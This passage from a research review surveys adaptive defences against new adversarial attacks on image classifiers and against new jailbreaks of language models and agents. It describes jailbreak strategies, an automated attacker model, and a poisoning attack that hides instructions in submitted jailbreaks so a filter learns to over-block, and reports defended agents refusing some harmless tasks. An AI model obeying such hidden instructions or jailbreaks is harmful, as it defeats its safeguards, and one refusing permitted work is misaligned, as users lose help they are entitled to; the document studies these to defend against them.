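The paper's *Supplementary Materials for “Robustness Under Data Scarcity”* (2026) report that the mixture's features were closer to those of real FGSM examples than features from a single cluster were, with distances of 0.87 and 1.42 respectively. With ten examples per class on CIFAR-10, the new method's accuracy ranged from 68.43% to 74.85% across five attacks, compared with 60.03% to 65.89% for SSEAT. In a harder ImageNet test, where each stage supplied ten random classes with at most ten examples per class, the new method's accuracy was 22.36% to 33.27%,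 compared with 15.06% to 24.16% for SSEAT.

These results may also come from images generated in advance. In a test with PGD on ImageNet, all seven methods were more accurate against 50 steps than against 20. The new method, for example, had 27.66% accuracy against 50 steps and 24.12% against 20 in one pair of tests. If the attack had been run directly on the finished model, 50 steps should have found at least about as many failures as 20. Wang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future research.

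### Robust model soups

Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, use the new examples only to choose between models. The defender prepares several networks in advance by fine-tuning copies of one robust network on different norms. A "soup" is a single network whose parameters are a weighted average of theirs:

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ, where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

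Averaging works because the copies share a starting point, so their parameters still correspond. The soup takes no longer to run than one of the original networks, and changing the averaging weights requires no further training. These weights can also be negative, which moves the soup away from one of the networks.

On CIFAR-10, they started with an ℓ∞-trained WRN-28-10 and fine-tuned copies on ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks for ten epochs each. The best soup had 42.0% union accuracy over the three norms, compared with 47.2% for MAX, which trained on all three attacks together. This soup combined only the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 networks, which is consistent with Croce and Hein's finding that training on those two norms is enough.

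A soup weighted 0.9 on the ℓ∞ network and 0.1 on the ℓ2 network was more robust to ℓ∞ attacks than the ℓ∞ network alone. The soups' accuracies come from direct 40-step attacks on each soup, so they are much better evidence than CAD's gray-box results.

To test adaptation from examples, Croce and colleagues used four versions of a vision transformer, three trained on different norms and one on clean images. They tried 460 combinations of the models' weights, called soups, on ImageNet and seven variants of it, which included sketches, artistic renderings and corrupted photographs. Using about 1,000 labelled images to choose a soup for each dataset gave an average accuracy of 64.24%. The best single soup for all eight datasets averaged 59.46%, and the best other method in the comparison averaged 60.14%. When they used fewer images, about 100 were enough to choose a soup reliably.

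None of these eight datasets contains adversarial attacks. The paper claims soups can adapt quickly to new attacks, but it shows this kind of selection only for natural changes, which do not respond to the defender's choice. A soup might classify 100 stored attack examples correctly just because its parameters differ from those of the model the attacker used. To rule this out, the defender would have to rerun the attack on the soup, which requires the missing algorithm.

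A soup is also limited by the networks in it. If none of them resists warps, changing the weights is unlikely to give much protection against StAdv. Croce and colleagues suggest fine-tuning another network when a new attack appears and adding it to the soup, but this again requires enough attacked images for training.

### Adapting to each input

Test-time defences need no labelled examples. Some alter each input before classifying it (purification), while others adjust the model's parameters or internal activations. Both kinds usually solve a small optimization problem for every image.

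*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) evaluates nine such defences with attacks that account for the adaptation. The table covers the eight tested on CIFAR-10 within an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The fixed model is the same network without adaptation.

| How the defence adapts | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy under the new attacks | Fixed model | Inference time |
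|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes features through a differential equation | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Raises the loss summed over all classes | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Raises confidence in the model's first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Makes predictions agree across altered copies | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Takes a learned purification step | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
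| Removes signs of attack found by a detector | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Restores similarity between views of an image | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Removes noise with a generative model (ADP) | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

No defence clearly improved a network that was already robust. Four did slightly or noticeably worse than their fixed models, although a difference of one or two points means little on 1,000 test images. ADP gave an ordinary network some real robustness, but it slows down every prediction, and adversarial training can provide much more robustness without that delay.

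The defence that raises the model's confidence in its first answer can make the model look more robust in tests than it is. It cannot correct a mistake, because the answer stays the same, but it flattens the loss, which leaves gradient and score-based attacks with little information to use. RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted label, reduced the accuracy of both the defended and fixed models to 66.6%.

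Croce and colleagues had to attack other defences differently. They replaced adaptation that was hard to differentiate with a simpler function while calculating gradients, and averaged gradients over several runs when the adaptation was random.

They also found a fault in tests that attack the fixed model and reuse the resulting images. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if it finds no successful alteration, so most of the images it returns for a robust model are unaltered. The differential-equation defence had 60.9% accuracy with this default, but 52.2% when the attack kept its highest-loss alterations even if they had not fooled the fixed model.

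The CAD paper also uses ADP as a baseline and reports 71.8% to 77.2% accuracy on ImageNet-100 in the gray-box setting. The dataset and radius differ, but the 33.7% result on CIFAR-10 shows that gray-box accuracy can be a poor guide to accuracy against an attacker who knows the defence.

The 2022 tests used ordinary ℓ∞ attacks, so they don't show whether adaptation helps when the threat model changes. But under any threat model, a defence would still have to withstand an attacker who accounts for the adaptation.

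### Choosing between the three

| Method | Data from the new attack | Work after it appears | Evidence against an attacker who responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | One to 15 labelled images per class in tests | Four epochs on part of the classifier | White-box tests only with unlimited examples |
| Model soup | About 100 labelled images, judging by natural changes | Scoring up to several hundred soups | Direct attacks on soups for known norms, not on soups chosen from attack examples |
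| Test-time adaptation | None | No update, but predictions took 2 to 518 times as long | No clear gain for networks that were already robust |

None of these methods provides a proven guarantee. CAD and soups should take much less time than a regularized CRT update, which takes roughly three hours, so they could be a useful first response to attackers who keep reusing the same images. The defender should not consider the vulnerability fixed until the updated system has withstood a new search for images that fool it.

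The few examples may also help the defender identify the kind of alteration the attacker is using. In tests on corrupted photographs, the best soups gave more weight to the ℓ1 network for strong pixelation and to the ℓ∞ network for strong JPEG compression. If similar clues identify a new threat model, the defender can write an attack for it, generate as many examples as needed and fine-tune with replay.

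## Updating language models and their filters against new jailbreaks

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers keep finding new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get the harmful answer anyway. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023. It was considered robust, but by March 2024 an attack that disguises requests as programming tasks had broken it.

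### What changes when the input is text

Text has no agreed distance measure for defining a threat model, whereas image attacks can be bounded by an ℓp ball. Counting changed words doesn't work, because adding "not" reverses a sentence's meaning and translation preserves it while changing every word. A "new attack" on a language model is therefore usually a new prompting strategy, such as role play or encoding the request, with no exact definition of which prompts it includes.

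Attack success is also harder to measure for language models than for classifiers. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, but deciding whether a written answer is harmful takes judgment, which researchers usually leave to another language model. The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, an attack succeeded on 100% of requests when scored by a fixed rule, but on fewer than half when scored by a language model.

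Most studies report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets a harmful answer. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score of zero, so the rate means little unless the study also measures how the model treats harmless requests.

### Transfer between text attacks

An attack's success is easier to define for models that score texts. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) studied three kinds: retrievers, which find passages for a search query; rerankers, which put those passages in order; and reward models, which rate answers while a language model is being trained. An attack that edits an irrelevant passage succeeds if the passage then ranks first, and one that inserts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage succeeds if the score goes up.

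Each model was trained on different attacks and tested on all of them. HotFlip uses gradients to choose which words or word parts to swap. PGD works as it does for images, but searches an ℓ2 ball around the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the model. The table shows percent attack success against the reranker. The last column shows ranking quality without an attack (higher is better).

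| Training | Simple edits | HotFlip | Inserted sentence | Inserted query | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 94.2 | 97.9 | 21.1 | 3.08 | 61.5 |
| Simple edits | 75.6 | 95.2 | 23.0 | 3.05 | 62.1 |
| HotFlip | 85.2 | 88.3 | 21.8 | 2.96 | 61.5 |
| PGD | 91.1 | 97.6 | 20.1 | 3.29 | 62.2 |
| Inserted content | 96.2 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 61.9 |
| All four | 80.8 | 94.5 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 62.4 |

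Training on edits or on PGD barely helped against inserted content, and training on inserted content made the reranker slightly weaker against edits. Training on all four worked well against insertions and also helped against edits. Unlike most of the image networks, the reranker did not lose accuracy on normal inputs.

The success rates for edits are high because the attacker could make up to 512 rounds of edits. Using all four kinds of training raised the average number of rounds HotFlip needed from 62 to 151, counting failed attacks as 512. Tamber and colleagues found that smaller limits made models look more robust than they were, as short searches do for images.

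Transfer also depends on the model. For reward models, training on inserted content raised the average number of HotFlip rounds from 94 to 142, while PGD training raised it to 123.

### Latent adversarial training

Searching for bad prompts during training is slow, because words cannot be changed by small steps along a gradient. Latent adversarial training (LAT), which Casper and colleagues explored in 2024 as a defence against unforeseen failures, avoids this by changing the model's internal activations instead. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses a version with this objective:

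min over θ, max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), with ‖δ‖₂ < 6

Here x is a prompt, y is a harmless answer, ỹ is a harmful one, f(x) is the model's activations at some layer, and g is the rest of the model. The loss L is low when the model is likely to produce a given answer. The search finds a δ that makes the harmful answer more likely and the harmless one less likely, and training then adjusts the weights θ to do the opposite. This version runs 16 steps of PGD, at the embedding layer and at layers 8, 16 and 24, and fine-tunes the model for 500 steps.

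LAT therefore has a precise threat model, but it consists of activations, and nobody knows which prompts fall inside it.

The search also depends on which harmful answer it targets. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) removes the fixed target and reports that training then covers a broader range of harmful behaviour. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) also replaces the search with random noise, which it adds to selected layers during 20 steps of training. It then blends the trained weights with the original ones to preserve the model's general abilities. The added noise and the blending resemble the noise penalties and model soups used for images.

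Wang and colleagues tested a LAT model on six published attacks. Three never succeeded, two succeeded 2% of the time, and one that uses programming tasks succeeded 29% of the time. A language model they had trained to attack a different defender succeeded against the LAT model on 60% of harmful goals. The LAT model averaged 47.2% on eleven tests of general ability, compared with 56.2% for a model defended by circuit breakers, a method that alters how a model represents harmful content internally. Most of the gap came from two tests, one of following instructions and one of programming, where the LAT model scored 3.8% and the circuit-breaker model scored 57.2%.

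### Learning from a few observed jailbreaks

Rapid response, which Peng and colleagues proposed in 2024, starts after a jailbreak appears. In a step called proliferation, a language model writes many variations on the few observed examples. The defender then fine-tunes a filter on these variations. This eases the shortage of examples that limited Continual Adversarial Defense, because a language model can imitate a prompting strategy without knowing the attacker's algorithm.

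An attacker can corrupt the variations by tampering with the examples they are based on. *Rapid Poison* (2026) describes an attack that hides instructions in a submitted jailbreak, so that the model writing the variations produces training data of the attacker's choosing. The updated filter then wrongly blocked 98% of harmless prompts on the targeted subject. Using a model trained to ignore hidden instructions to write the variations reduced this to 0%, though the paper warns that stronger hidden instructions could probably defeat any such model.

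*Test-Time Immunization* (2025) updates the language model itself. While the model is in use, a detector flags jailbreaks and stores each one with a refusal, and the model trains on these pairs. The detector also trains on the prompts it has flagged, so a mistake could make similar mistakes more likely.

#### AdaptiveGuard

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a filter from GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters. The filter labels each prompt safe or unsafe before it reaches the main model. It also measures how far the prompt's internal features lie from those of ordinary safe and unsafe prompts. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the filter treats the prompt as a new kind of attack and updates a small set of added weights.

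Filters need updates because fixed ones can miss unfamiliar attacks. Llama Guard, a widely used filter with 8 billion parameters, blocked 72% of plainly worded unsafe prompts but only 12% of encoded ones.

Yang and colleagues tested the AdaptiveGuard filter on ten attacks, starting from the same version each time and updating it on one prompt at a time. It reached its best result after a median of two prompts, compared with four for Llama Guard updated the same way. For the slowest attack, it needed 38 prompts. Each update took about 0.6 seconds.

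They also updated one filter through all ten attacks in sequence. It blocked every test prompt from each attack, or 98% on average when they stopped each update early. They conclude that the filter retains what it learned from earlier attacks, but each score comes from a test right after the update for that attack, so the scores do not measure forgetting. Retesting the filter on all ten attacks after the last update would have measured it in about five seconds, since the test sets contain 500 prompts in total and the filter takes about 0.01 seconds for each.

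The results on ordinary prompts are also hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged prompts that were unsafe with the share of unsafe prompts that the filter caught. After the updates, AdaptiveGuard scored about 85% on 640 unsafe and 314 safe prompts. If "unsafe" is the class to detect, a filter that blocked everything would score 80.3%. A version that updated all its weights scored almost exactly 80% after every attack, so it may have been blocking nearly everything. AdaptiveGuard's 85% is better, but we can't tell from the score how many harmless prompts it blocked.

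Wrongly blocking unusual but harmless prompts is a greater concern. One of the ten attacks translates requests into Zulu, and a filter trained on unsafe Zulu prompts but no safe ones could learn to block all Zulu prompts. The detector's reported accuracy also implies that it flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts as new attacks. Yang and colleagues used only correctly flagged jailbreaks for updates, so their results do not measure the harm such mistakes could do.

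### Training an attacker alongside the defender

Instead of waiting for new jailbreaks, Wang and colleagues trained a second language model to invent them. Each cycle of their method, Lifelong Safety Alignment, works as follows:

1. The attacker writes prompts for about 4,000 harmful goals. It starts with strategies that GPT-4o extracted from ten research papers on jailbreaks.
2. Two other models judge the defender's answers and sort the attempts into successes and failures.
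3. The attacker studies its failures and tries again, until it has succeeded on 95% of the goals or used up five rounds. Training on its successes makes it stronger.
4. The defender trains to refuse the successful prompts. It also trains on 20,000 ordinary conversations, to keep it helpful, and on XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting needless refusals.

The defender always restarts from its original weights, which prevents forgetting from building up over successive updates. The method never empties the store of successful prompts, so later updates apparently replay earlier prompts. This makes the second update closer to retraining on all known attacks than to fine-tuning the latest model.

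Wang and colleagues ran two cycles, starting from the model with circuit breakers. The table shows attack success rates in percent. The trained attacker made eight attempts at each of 100 new goals, and a goal counted as a success if any attempt worked. The last column shows results for a published attack that was not a source of the attacker's strategies.

| Defender | Six published attacks, average | Attacker before further training | Attacker after further training | Attack left out |
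|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.5 | 55 | 73 | 100 |
| After first update | 0.2 | 4 | 9 | 96 |
| After second update | 0.0 | 7 | Not reported | 38 |

The paper gives the original average as 15.0%, but the six figures it lists average 12.5%. Nearly all of the 12.5% came from the attack that uses programming tasks, whose rate fell from 68.5% to zero.

The zero success rate after the second update is direct evidence that the defender kept its resistance to all six attacks. The result against the trained attacker is less certain. The first update cut that attacker's success rate from 73% to 4%, and training the attacker further raised it to 9%. The rate fell to 7% after the second update, but Wang and colleagues did not train the attacker again, so this figure may understate how often an adaptive attacker could succeed. The drop from 9% to 7% is also a difference of only two goals out of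 100.

The results also depend heavily on the attacker's strength. Even after training, an attacker built from an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model succeeded on only 8% of goals against the original defender, while one built from a 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason step by step succeeded on 73%. Anyone who tested the defender only against the weaker attacker would have thought it was nearly secure.

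The defender's average score for general ability barely changed, from 56.20% to 56.32%, but its mathematics score fell from 75.4% to 68.5% and its score on one programming test rose from 28.7% to 42.7%. The main results do not show how often the defender refused harmless requests, and XSTest could no longer measure this fairly because the defender had trained on it.

### Storing rules instead of changing weights

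A defender can also leave the model's weights alone and store what it learns as text. *Self-Evolving Defense* (SED; Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a code editor. When the agent finishes a task, a judge reads everything the agent did. If the judge finds harm, SED turns the failure into a written rule that describes what to check for and how to respond. It merges similar rules or groups them under more general ones. For each later task, SED adds the three most relevant rules and the general rules above them to the agent's instructions.

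Le and colleagues tested SED with two attackers that revise their prompts after seeing the defended model's answers. AutoDAN-Turbo builds a collection of strategies, and X-Teaming attacks over several turns of conversation. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. "Best fixed defence" is the lowest rate among four existing defences that do not learn from new attacks.

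| Model | Attacker | No defence | Best fixed defence | SED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0 | 79.7 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0 | 35.2 | 7.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3 | 23.1 | 7.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6 | 10.1 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4 | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1 | 13.9 | 10.5 |

SED did best in every case, but its lead was large mainly on DeepSeek V4 Flash, the weakest of the three models. On the other two, its lead was sometimes less than two points.

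Writing rules based on past attacks worked better than storing the attacks as examples. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, showing the model past successful attacks lowered AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate from 98.0% to 42.3%. Giving the model rules based on those attacks instead lowered the rate to 28.1%, and organizing the rules lowered it to 17.8%.

Continued learning also helped. Over a whole run against GLM-5.2, X-Teaming succeeded on 23.4% of requests with no defence, 13.4% when Le and colleagues stopped adding rules after 100 harmful requests, and 9.4% when the rules kept growing. However, SED learns a new rule only after an attack has worked. The earliest attacks in a run often succeeded because SED had no rules yet, though a defender could start with rules from known attacks.

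The rules made the agent somewhat more cautious. With 14 rules learned from harmful tasks, it refused 5.1% of harmless multi-step tasks, up from none. On a set of 250 harmless chat prompts, refusals rose from 2.4% to 4.0%. Letting SED keep learning during the harmless tasks made the agent slightly less useful, because some legitimate tasks include steps that look harmful on their own, which led the judge to create rules that blocked similar tasks.

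Leaving the weights unchanged prevents ordinary forgetting, but an old rule can still become useless if newer rules take its place among the three selected, or if a merger removes an important detail. Le and colleagues did not test for this, because they started each benchmark with no rules and did not repeat earlier attacks at the end. Their attackers also could see only the agent's answers. An attacker who could read the rules, or trick the judge into creating bad ones, might do better.

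#### EvoDefense

*EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) combines stored examples with weight updates. A small classifier sends suspicious requests to a guard model, which replaces each one with a summary of the task, its risks and instructions for a safe answer. Another model scores the answer, and the guard can try again if the score is low. During training, the system stores these attempts and trains the guard to prefer the instructions that led to safer answers. It does not use the stored attempts during testing, so the results measure what the guard learned through weight updates.

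AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 30.5% to 45.3% of HarmBench requests against four undefended models, and on 5.6% to 11.3% when it adapted to EvoDefense. But EvoDefense had trained on AutoDAN-Turbo attacks against one of these models, so the test shows resistance to a known attack that can adapt. SED, in contrast, had to learn from attacks as they arrived. The two systems also protected different models, so comparing the attack success rates would not establish which approach is better.

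Li and colleagues trained the system on TAP, an attack that refines prompts through a branching search, then retested it on prompts from AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack it had trained on earlier. Attack success fell from 8.4% to 5.9% on Gemini 3 Flash and from 2.2% to 1.6% on Claude Haiku 4.5, and stayed at 0.9% on GPT-5. The only sign of forgetting was a small rise on the four open models, where the classifier missed 0.6% of prompts from GCG, another earlier training attack, up from at most 0.3%. These retests used prompts written for the undefended models, so they don't show whether AutoDAN-Turbo could adapt to the updated guard.

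EvoDefense only slightly lowered the quality of answers to ordinary requests. Across seven models, the share of answers that a judge preferred to a reference model's fell by 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points. The test used the same collection of ordinary requests as the training, and it did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### Which image-classifier findings carry over

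| Finding for image classifiers | Evidence from these language-model studies |
|---|---|
| Training on one kind of attack can leave a model open to others | Strong for scoring models |
| Training on several kinds together gives broader protection | Strong for scoring models |
| A weak attacker makes a defence look better than it is | Found for both scoring models and chat models |
| A few examples can be enough for a useful update | Found for AdaptiveGuard, but only on fixed prompts |
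| Learning a new attack can remove much of the resistance to an old one | Two studies retested old attacks and found little or no loss |
| Replay limits this loss | Lifelong Safety Alignment apparently uses replay, but had no comparison without it |
| A penalty before release can improve the results of later updates | No test |
| Limiting variation under known attacks limits the loss under new ones | No test |

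Language models may still be prone to severe forgetting, even though these studies did not find it. Wang and colleagues restarted from the original model, and Li and colleagues retested after only one further attack. Neither group trained a model on a long sequence of very different attacks, using only the newest one at each step, which is how Dai and colleagues produced the worst forgetting in image networks.

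The variation bounds are harder to apply to text because they require a set of allowed inputs for each original input. LAT provides such a set for activations, so a defender could measure how much the model's outputs vary within it. To relate this to jailbreaks, the defender could rewrite the same harmful requests using many known strategies and record how far each strategy moves the activations. If models whose outputs vary less within the LAT set also withstood more of the strategies left out of training, that would be some evidence for penalizing variation in language models, even without a proof.
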